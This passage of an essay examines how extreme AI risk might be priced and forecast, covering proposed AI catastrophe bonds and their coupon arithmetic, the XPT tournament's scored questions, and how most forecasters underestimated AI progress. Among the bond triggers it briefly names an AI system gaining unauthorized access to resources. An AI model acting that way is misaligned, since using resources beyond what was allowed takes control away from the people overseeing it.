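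Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass hurricane losses on to investors, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI companies issue them too. Each company would pay investors a yearly return, called a coupon, which would be higher for companies with worse scores on an independent index of safety practices. Investors would lose their money if the bond were triggered. The trigger could be a court ruling, a measurable event such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to resources, or total losses across the industry.

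The proposal also shows how people price a risk with no loss history. It assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average, and that they'd want an extra four to six times that amount for bearing an uncertain risk:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

The 2% isn't estimated from data. The multiple is based on an analogy with existing bonds, which have historically paid two to five times the expected loss, and more when the risk was new or hard to model. With these figures, five companies each paying about $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of coverage.

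Someone who saw only the price couldn't work out the risk. A 12% coupon fits an expected loss of 4% if investors want an extra return of twice the expected loss, and 1.7% if they want six times. As with the fund manager's crash contracts, ten quiet years would be only weak evidence that the yearly risk was 2% rather than 4%.

AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, it would be a sign that the risk is higher than companies or regulators assume. It could equally mean that investors distrust the trigger or don't want to lose money in the same month that their technology shares crash. The safety index has the same weakness as any other warning sign, because bond buyers would have to assume that companies with better scores are less likely to cause a disaster.

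Insurers have begun using catastrophe bonds to cover data centers, according to ProgramBusiness' *Insurers Turn to Catastrophe Bonds to Expand Data Center Risk Coverage* (2026). Those bonds cover risks to the buildings and equipment, so their prices provide little information about the harm AI systems might do.

### Does skill on short questions carry over?

If people who forecast well over a few years were also better at judging extinction risk, these specially designed bets would be unnecessary, because markets or anyone else could give more weight to people with good records.

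The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity partly tested this. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on the questions and tried to persuade one another. The two groups still ended far apart on the probability of extinction from AI. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, near the bottom of the experts' middle range.

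The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the first 38 questions. Superforecasters did much worse than experts on AI progress. Besides the Mathematical Olympiad, the questions covered scores on three tests of language models:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
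| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Together, the four outcomes favor the experts by somewhere between roughly four to one, the figure from the Olympiad alone, and about 65 to one, the figure if the outcomes were independent. They aren't independent, because all of them depended on how fast language models improved. The experts were further off on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

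Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that predicts no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

Forecasts made since then have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In 2025, Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

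The pattern isn't universal. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in one survey was 40% for the FrontierMath test, close to the actual score of 40.7%, but 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test. Alexander still describes AI as an anomaly, a field where methods that work almost everywhere else seem to fail. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but earlier in 2026 the best forecasters, human and AI, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

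One of Todd's observations is directly relevant to catastrophe. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Many people who badly underestimated what AI systems would be able to do were therefore still right about the consequences, at least in the short run.

Suppose a superforecaster arrived at 0.38% by giving a 50% chance to extremely powerful AI by 2100, and a 0.76% chance of extinction if it came. Recent progress might convince her that it will certainly come. Her estimate would then double to 0.76%, still far below the 12% at the top of the experts' middle range. She might also decide that faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, and raise the chance of extinction if it came, but she couldn't work out from test scores how much to raise it. A good record of forecasting AI progress is therefore a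 reason to trust somebody about when powerful AI will arrive, but a much weaker reason to trust them about whether people will survive it.

The near-zero correlation in the tournament between accuracy and estimates of extinction doesn't prove that skill fails to carry over. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says it takes around 100 questions to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one, and the tournament has settled 38. More will settle in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "Yes" would favor the experts by nine to one.

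The tournament's questions about catastrophes by 2030 will be less useful because most of the forecasts were very low, and a few years without a catastrophe would be little evidence of which low forecast was more accurate.
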